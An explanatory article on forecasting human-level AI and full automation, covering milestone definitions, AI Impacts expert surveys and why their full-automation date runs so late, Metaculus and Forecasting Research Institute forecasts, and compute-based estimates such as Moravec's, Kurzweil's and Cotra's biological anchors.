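# Forecasting Human-Level AI, Full Automation and the Period After

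## What exactly is being forecast?

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will be able to do the work that people do, how quickly they will go on to do all of it, and what the world will be like afterwards. Forecasters survey AI researchers, run prediction platforms, extrapolate computing power and test scores, or study the long-run growth of the economy. Their answers differ widely. In November 2026, one group of forecasters expected machines able to replace AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The researchers who answered a large survey in 2023 gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2116. Part of the gap comes from real disagreement and part from the three years between the forecasts, but the two groups were also predicting different events.

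### The milestones

Human-level AI, in the strict sense, means machines that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Surveys call it high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. The definition goes back to a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) kept it for the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which questioned 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They told respondents to leave out anything that requires being human, such as jury service.

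Full automation is the same idea as human-level AI, applied to jobs rather than tasks. It arrives when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues point out that since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks, a world with human-level AI should already have full automation or be close to it. Yet respondents predicted that full automation would come about seventy years after human-level AI.

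Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the looser and more popular term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that set the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, done better than the median person paid to do them. That is much easier than doing every task, since the tasks left out could include the hardest ones.

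Because "AGI" can mean so many things, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, mostly uses narrower terms, two of which recur throughout the recent debate. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists, roughly, when an AI company would rather have only its automated researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Under the working test in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), such a system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not automate them all at once, since there may be too few chips to run that many copies. When the group does write "AGI", as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means TED-AI.

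The table orders these milestones by how much each demands.

| Milestone | Range of work | Standard to meet | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | AI research | the best human researchers | no |
| AGI | most economically valuable work | human level, variously defined | depends on the definition |
| TED-AI | virtually all cognitive tasks | top experts in each field | no |
| Human-level AI | every task | human workers, on quality and on cost | yes |
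| Full automation | every occupation | human workers, on quality and on cost | yes |

The order is approximate near the top of the table. SAR covers a narrow range of tasks but requires a high level of skill, and a system could in principle meet some of the easier definitions of AGI without being good at choosing research directions. Some sources also rank TED-AI above HLMI, including Sarma and colleagues, who use HLMI in an older and weaker sense, in which machines do most professions as well as a typical person. The stricter survey wording reverses that ranking because it requires HLMI to do physical work such as plumbing, which TED-AI does not require.

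Transformative AI has no row in the table because its definition doesn't specify any abilities. The term, which Sarma and colleagues trace to Holden Karnofsky in 2016, covers any AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A fairly limited system could qualify if everybody used it, while even a machine able to do everything would not qualify until it was used outside the laboratory.

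### One electrician, several dates

That last case shows how easily a forecast about machines turns into a forecast about society. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a system with some capability first exists, when firms and people build it into their ordinary work, and when its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. They note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

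One task in the 2023 survey was installing the wiring in a new home, and the pooled answers gave even odds that this would be feasible for a machine in 17 years, around 2040. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it in under a year. The forecast is therefore about when such a machine could be built, whether or not anyone builds it. It also covers only one part of an electrician's job. Electricians also trace faults in old houses, so a machine that can only wire new buildings would not replace them.

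The robots come into use later, because manufacturers have to produce them in quantity, building firms have to find them cheaper than a crew, and inspectors and insurers have to accept the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the first firms adopt them in 2045. The electrification of American factories is a precedent for the third date. Productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption, according to the historical research that Sarma and colleagues cite. A similar lag would put the measurable change between 2065 and 2085, 25 to 45 years after the robot became feasible.

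The lag could be far shorter for work done at a screen. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. The electrification figures show that the dates can be decades apart, but they are poor evidence that this will happen with software.

The survey questions concern only the first date, and they instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nonetheless describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question ruled out. Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some respondents misread the question in the same way.

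Even the first date, when AI can do the work, can be hard to pin down. Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than their results on tidy benchmark problems would suggest. If he is right, AI will be able to do the work in tests before it can do it on the job. Some forecasters care most about a date that fits none of these stages. Zvi Mowshowitz's list, on his blog thezvi, of what people may mean by "timelines" includes the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change how events play out. That point could come before any change shows up in statistics.

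### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. People tend to quote one year from it, usually the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the milestone will have been reached. The 10% point is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). (He has since moved to much earlier dates.) The distribution is lopsided, with five years between the 10% point and the median and more than fifty between the median and the 90% point. Saying "Lifland expects it in 2032" would summarize the middle fairly but hide the real chances that it arrives very soon or takes most of the century. Someone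 preparing for a dangerous technology may care more about the 10% point than about the median.

A survey's published median comes from an average of many respondents' curves. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, then average all the curves. If one respondent gives 90% by 2040 and another gives 10%, the average is 50% by 2040, a view that neither of them holds.

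Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition matters because the same post urges AI companies and governments to bring about such a slowdown. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate the chance that the condition holds. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely (all three numbers are invented). Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so she thinks SAR in 2027 is less likely than not, even though she considers it likely if there is no slowdown.

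The surveys' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are also conditional, because respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The questions about full automation did not state this assumption, so the two sets of forecasts are not conditional on the same thing.

### "When" and "how fast"

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone. The stretch that follows, in which AI goes from doing much of AI research to being far beyond people, is usually called takeoff. Its speed is a separate question, so two forecasters can agree that AI will reach the milestone in 2032 and still disagree completely about how capable it will be in 2033.

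*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore has a second set of forecasts. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three, to go from AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff to AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything. Arrival date and takeoff speed may still be linked, though it is unclear in which direction. In the group's model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo was not sure, because if the breakthrough comes late, huge amounts of computing power will already have accumulated and progress could be extremely fast.

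Much of the argument about speed is about the shape of a growth curve. Three shapes matter, and the following series all start at 10 and reach 12 after one year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Exponential | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | no value |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, here 2. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, here 1.2, so the growth rate stays at 20% and the doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level, here from 20% in the first year to 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% in the next four. This series takes three years to go from 10 to 20, a year and a half to reach 40 and nine months to reach 80, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Continued without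 end, these doubling times add up to six years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 6, and the formula (60 divided by the years remaining until year 6) goes to infinity there.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic fit amounts to a claim that growth will speed up sharply until something outside the formula stops it. Hyperbolic growth is also hard to recognise early. After two years the three series stand at 14, 14.4 and 15, and ordinary measurement error would hide the differences between them.

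### When machines do the research

The reason to expect faster-than-exponential progress in AI goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

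Good also thought this was beyond question, but many people have since disputed it, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks when quoting the passage. The argument is weakest on speed. Even if each machine can design a better one, the next improvement could take a week or ten years, and improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. More recent versions of the argument also start from a less capable machine than Good's. In the version AI Impacts put to its respondents, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and the resulting feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. SAR requires even less, since it needs to be good at only one kind of research, which is why forecasters watch it so closely even though it is at the bottom of the ladder.

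The last stage is the post-automation period, when machines do essentially all work, including research. It may begin later than full automation, which requires only that machines could be built for every job. People might keep some of the work for years by choice, by law, or because the robots have not yet been delivered.

Many authors think this period would differ in kind from earlier technological change, mainly because people would no longer set the pace. Every industrial transformation so far has depended on human researchers, who take some twenty-five years to raise and educate, need sleep, and grow in number slowly. The number of machine researchers would grow as fast as factories could make chips. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that AI agents that outdo the ablest people in nearly every field, while "thinking much faster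 than us", could soon number in the billions. Other limits would remain. Experiments need computing power, and in the AI Futures Project model a shortage of it already slows research once coding is automated. Crops would still have to grow and drug trials would still have to run. But these are limits of energy, materials and physical time, and forecasters used to the pace of human institutions have little experience of a world in which these are the only limits. Vernor Vinge and others have concluded that the period cannot be predicted at all.

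## What do experts and forecasters expect, and why do they put full automation so late?

The largest body of expert opinion on these dates comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. The expected date of human-level AI has moved closer with each new round. In every round, respondents have put full automation more than fifty years after human-level AI, which is odd, because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

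### Who answered

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of researchers who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. The team ran a pilot with 1,003 paid and 1,003 unpaid invitations, and decided from the results to offer everybody $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

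Because only 15% replied, the respondents may have been the people with strong views about AI. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found most were similar, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. These checks cover only traits that the team could look up, so the 85% who didn't reply might still have given different dates.

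The latest survey round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

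| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of human-level AI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for human-level AI as 2059, and some accounts still use that figure.)

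The big drop came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022. But researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two, so the change of sample probably doesn't explain the drop.

The two forecasts are no closer in proportion, although the gap in the last column has shrunk. Respondents in 2022 put human-level AI about 38 years away and full automation about 142. At the end of 2024 the figures were 18 and 74. Full automation was thus about four times as far off as human-level AI in both rounds, compared with less than three times in 2016.

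### What the respondents read

The human-level AI question is about "every task". Full automation requires that, for any occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more ...", in which "the task" refers to an occupation.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about human-level AI and 774 answered the one about full automation. AI Impacts assigned the questions to different respondents at random, so the gap between the two forecasts has to come from the questions. It doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves, since no one answered both.

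Respondents who were asked about full automation first estimated when machines could take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated a date for that too. Finally, they estimated when every occupation would be automatable.

AI Impacts also asked each question in two ways. Half the respondents to each question were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years (the "fixed-probabilities" framing). The other half were given three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities (the "fixed-years" framing). In principle, both framings should produce the same curve of probability over time.

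In practice, the two ways of asking produce different answers. Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of retail salespeople in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could do this job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When they were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. For human-level AI, the combined answers put the 50% point 17 years away when people gave years and 34 years away when they gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both kinds of answer.

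### How the answers become one date

Averaging the years doesn't work as a way to combine forecasts, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When respondents had to name a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years away.

AI Impacts averages probabilities instead. Its analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth, lopsided curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's answers. They then average the curves and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%.

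A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found cases where one of a respondent's answers had almost no effect on the fitted curve. One person gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Curves that match every answer exactly still give nearly the same overall result.

The choice of average can matter much more. Suppose three people give probabilities of 2%, 5% and 80% for an early year. The mean is 29%, but the median is 5%. For a much later year they give 20%, 97% and 99%, so the mean is 72% and the median is 97%. A few high answers raise the mean for early years and a few low answers reduce it for later years, so the averaged forecast is more spread out over time than the typical respondent's own.

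Respondents disagree sharply about full automation. When Adamczewski ran the original method on the 2023 data, the averaged probability reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (slightly before the published 2116) and 80% only in 2843. Most respondents' curves show full automation as nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority's do not, and these keep the average down for centuries. The answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the published median falls between two groups and describes neither group's expectations well. Answers about human-level AI also vary a lot, but they don't split in this way.

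### Why the two dates don't fit together

*high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Grace meant "task" very broadly, so that an entire occupation counts as one complicated task. On that reading, human-level AI includes full automation, and for any year *t* the probabilities have to satisfy

P(full automation by *t*) ≥ P(human-level AI by *t*).

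Human-level AI should therefore come at the same time as full automation or later, but the survey's averaged forecasts put it much earlier. The averaged chance of human-level AI reaches 50% in 2047 and is higher by 2051. The averaged chance of full automation by 2051 should be at least as high, but it is 20%, at least 30 percentage points lower.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why experts put full automation so late. They list some differences between the questions, and it is possible to check how much several explanations would account for.

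The form of the answer does not explain the gap between forecasts for human-level AI and full automation. AI Impacts used two framings for both questions, and the gap appears in each, although the choice of framing moves the date of human-level AI by 17 years. Among people who filled in years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for human-level AI and 70 for full automation. Among people who filled in probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for human-level AI and 2% for full automation.

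The full-automation question didn't tell respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so perhaps they allowed for wars and collapses. But to lower a chance of just over 50% to 20%, they would have needed to think a major disruption of science at least 60% likely by 2051, since a 40% chance of avoiding one gives 0.4 × 50% = 20%. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average one is.

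Respondents may have estimated when machines would actually replace people, even though they were told to consider only feasibility. Slow adoption could therefore explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, adoption would have to be very slow, since even the electrification of factories, the usual example of slow adoption, took only two to four decades to raise productivity.

People who have just estimated when surgery will be automated, and then tried to name the job that will hold out longest, have the hard cases fresh in mind. Someone who reads "every task" without answering those questions first may think instead of the tasks AI researchers usually think about, such as writing code or answering questions. This seems the most likely main cause, but the survey can't confirm it, because everyone who estimated a date for full automation had answered the earlier questions first. Giving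 a random half of them the full-automation question on its own would be an easy way to test this.

A separate survey question also gives a more direct reason to doubt that researchers expect a gap of seventy years. AI Impacts told another 282 respondents to assume that human-level AI exists and asked how soon machines would be vastly better than people at all professions, which is more than full automation requires. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty, so the typical expected lag is under thirty years.

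Another 298 people estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological progress, for instance tenfold. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. If human-level AI arrived in 2047 and progress became ten times faster in 2077, the 39 years left until 2116 would hold about 390 years of progress at the old rate. It would be strange if automating the remaining jobs took that much progress, so these answers also make 2116 seem late for full automation.

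Respondents were more skeptical of a faster feedback loop. Of the 299 who judged the intelligence-explosion argument, which says such a loop could make progress ten times faster within five years, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24% thought the chance about even, and 47% thought it unlikely.

So the 69-year gap is weak evidence about how long the transition from human-level AI to full automation would take. Economic factors could still cause a real lag, but the survey didn't measure one.

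### A combined estimate

If both questions concern roughly the same event, their answers can be pooled. Adamczewski did this for the 2023 data, using the median respondent instead of the mean, and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

His reason is partly that the human-level AI date, which is more exciting, gets far more attention than the full-automation date. AI Impacts led its own announcement of the 2022 survey round, *2022 ai expert survey results*, with a forecast of 37 years, and conceded that the figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation.

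Pooling stops anyone from picking the date they like, but it doesn't show which question got the better answers. If the job questions made people think harder, their considered opinion is closer to 2116. If the people answering those questions were picturing adoption, it is closer to 2047. The 2073 date is a compromise, because we don't know which is true. Adamczewski himself is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and he has very little confidence that the median is the right average.

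He would rather not quote a single year, and the spread of the answers supports him. The middle half of respondents gave automation a 1% to 60% chance by 2048 and a 25% to 100% chance by 2103.

### What other forecasters say

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, runs a standing panel on AI. The programme collects numerical forecasts from AI specialists, experienced forecasters and the public, and checks them against events, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, said 2047.

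Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. A 50% chance of AGI by 2050 in the worlds where it comes this century, and an 80% chance of being in such a world, make 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which must be after 2050. (This treats the panel's medians as if they belonged to one person, so it is only approximate.)

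The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it needn't do plumbing or surgery. In that respect it is easier than AI Impacts' human-level AI, yet the experts expected it later than 2042, the date AI Impacts' respondents had given more than a year earlier. At least some of the difference must therefore come from who was asked or how they were asked. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the panel also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

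Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has much earlier dates and quite different milestones. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave a median date of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must convince judges in a text conversation that it is human, interpret a set of sentences that require common sense, pass the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

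About 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system." To qualify, a system has to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to catch it out, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on broad exams and programming problems. A machine could do all this and still be unable to replace a surgeon, or cost too much to compete with one. This forecast is ten years earlier than AI Impacts' 2042 partly because the two forecasts are for different events.

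| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | every task, physical ones included | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' respondents | December 2024 | every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
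| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | harder tests, including assembly | October 2032 |

Some researchers think AI has already passed easier milestones than full automation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two thirds therefore thought that AGI already exists or will arrive by 2031. The sample is small, and 52.4% of respondents said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough.

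All these figures predate 5 November 2026, when the research group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects the reactions of prominent forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo's statement that the intelligence explosion now looks set for 2027. These forecasters belong to a small circle that was already worried, and Anthropic had redacted the most important data from METR's report. Their reactions are not a reliable guide to what a new survey of two thousand conference authors would find.

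### What an average can establish

Averaging forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If one forecaster is ten years too early and another is ten years too late, the mean of their dates is right.

A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Let each forecast have a typical error of σ years, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The typical error of the mean of *n* forecasts is then

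σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If each forecaster's typical error is σ = 20 years and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.3 (both values are invented), the average of 100 forecasts has a typical error of 11.1 years and the average of 1,714 forecasts has one of 11.0. The extra 1,614 people reduce the error by about a month. AI Impacts' confidence band narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this reflects the larger sample and doesn't mean that respondents had come to agree. The band measures how precisely the team knows the average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

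The framing effect is one shared error visible in the survey. Two random groups of researchers with the same knowledge put human-level AI 17 and 34 years away because they had to fill in the form differently. Combining their answers gives a date in between, but the survey can't show that the true date also falls there.

The average also depends on whom the team invites. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the team finds people to invite. This could matter a lot, since university researchers and company researchers may hold different views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and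 Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found those in universities more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the companies.

The company researchers may know more, or they may just be more excited. They see unreleased systems, but they also chose to work at places whose business depends on rapid progress. Giving their forecasts more weight would probably make the average date earlier, but might not make it more accurate.

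The way forecasts changed in 2023 is another reason for caution. In a single year, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The dates for 32 concrete tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of the 32 tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, researchers seem to have changed their minds much more about the distant future than about the next few steps towards it.

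Grace and colleagues write that AI researchers know the technology but are not experts in forecasting, and that their predictions are one piece of evidence among several. The surveys do give good grounds for rejecting the claim that experts agree human-level AI is close, or that they agree it is far away. Repeated surveys with nearly constant wording also show that expectations have moved earlier. But a respondent's date may come from a careful model or a minute's thought, and the average gives both the same weight.

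## Can a date be derived from computing power?

Forecasters who start from computing power estimate how much calculation human-level AI would take, project how much a developer will be able to afford in each future year, and find the first year in which the developer can afford the required amount. Readers can check each of these steps, which they can't do with a survey answer. An amount of calculation is usually called compute, and it is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

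If developers can afford *C* today, the requirement is *R*, and the affordable amount grows *g*-fold each year, the wait in years is

log(*R*/*C*) ÷ log(*g*).

Researchers can roughly estimate *C* and *g* from public records, but nobody has measured *R*, because nobody has built the machine. For about fifty years, people have tried to estimate *R* from the human brain, the only working example of general intelligence.

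### Matching the brain's speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early attempt to derive a date from computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls estimating that the brain performs about 10¹² switching operations a second. The computers AI researchers then used performed 10⁶, so his estimate struck people as horribly pessimistic. But a chart he drew in 1974 showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade, a rate that would close the millionfold gap in thirty years.

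Moravec's later estimate, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), starts from the retina, because engineers can write programs that do something similar. The retina handles roughly ten images a second and picks out about a million edges and movements in each. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to find one of them, so matching the retina takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

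The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), forecasts that this much computing would cost a thousand dollars around 2023 and one cent around 2037, which requires the price to halve every ten months. He extended the same curve to reach his well-known date of 2045 for the singularity, by which he means a time of extremely rapid technological change. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the human race.

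These are estimates of speed, and a computer as fast as a brain can't necessarily do what a brain does. Kurzweil acknowledged this in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he described the hardware forecast as generally accepted and the software as the more controversial part.

Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, cited a calculation that, by Moravec's method, computing equivalent to a brain already cost about $3 an hour. No machine at that price could do a person's job, so computing speed alone is not enough. Other versions of the calculation gave dates from 2019 to 2087, largely because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser gave the method very little weight. Good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and powerful hardware is no use to people who don't know what to run on it. Computers had probably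 matched a honeybee's brain in computing power long before 2016, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home in the wild.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its performance on a huge quantity of data. The total computation this requires is a better candidate for *R* than the speed of the finished system. Cotra (2020) based a forecast on it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, written while she worked for Open Philanthropy, though she warned that her conclusions were not the foundation's official view. She forecast transformative AI, in the form of a single trained model running in many copies, rather than the surveys' human-level AI.

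Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, using several ways of counting what it took to "train" the brain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, set out the details in a 2022 summary.

The lifetime anchor treats a person's growth to adulthood as the training run. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain working at the speed Kurzweil estimated would perform about 10²⁵ operations by that age. Cotra's median is 10²⁸, a thousand times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower requirement would also have implied that programs that already existed, such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative.

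For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that the machine does about as much calculation per second of experience as a brain, and has as many parameters as a present-day network of that size would have. Scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how networks improve with size and data, then give the number of training examples. The total is

compute per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples.

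The middle term is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word in a sentence, but could be years for learning to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report and divided it into three ranges.

The genome anchor assumes a machine with the brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Each training example covers years of experience, because evolution provides little feedback on a set of genes until the animal has lived with them. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

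| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one person's development to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10³² |
| Genome | years per example, few parameters | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10³⁷ |
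| Evolution | all nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, including 30% for the medium-horizon anchor. She gave the evolution and genome anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

She then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, falling at most a millionfold, and that the compute algorithms needed would halve every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the gross domestic product (GDP) of the richest country. Combining all this gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

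In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040, and Epoch AI lists her probabilities as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she no longer required a machine that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

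### What the requirement does to the date

In September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold every year. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is 2,000 times larger than the 2025 run, so developers would reach it in 4.7 years (log 2,000 ÷ log 5). A requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is two billion times larger and would take 13.3 years.

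Better algorithms shorten the wait because they let a developer get the same performance from less compute. If they reduce the compute required by two-thirds each year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 15 a year instead of 5.

| Requirement (FLOP, with 2025 algorithms) | Years, from compute alone | Years, with better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10³⁰ | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 10³⁶ | 13.3 | 7.9 |
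| 10⁴¹ | 20.5 | 12.2 |

In the middle column, the wait is almost nineteen years longer for the highest requirement than for the lowest. Including algorithmic progress shortens the wait by at most about eight years. A forecaster who knew the growth rates exactly could therefore still not tell whether the date is 2027 or 2046.

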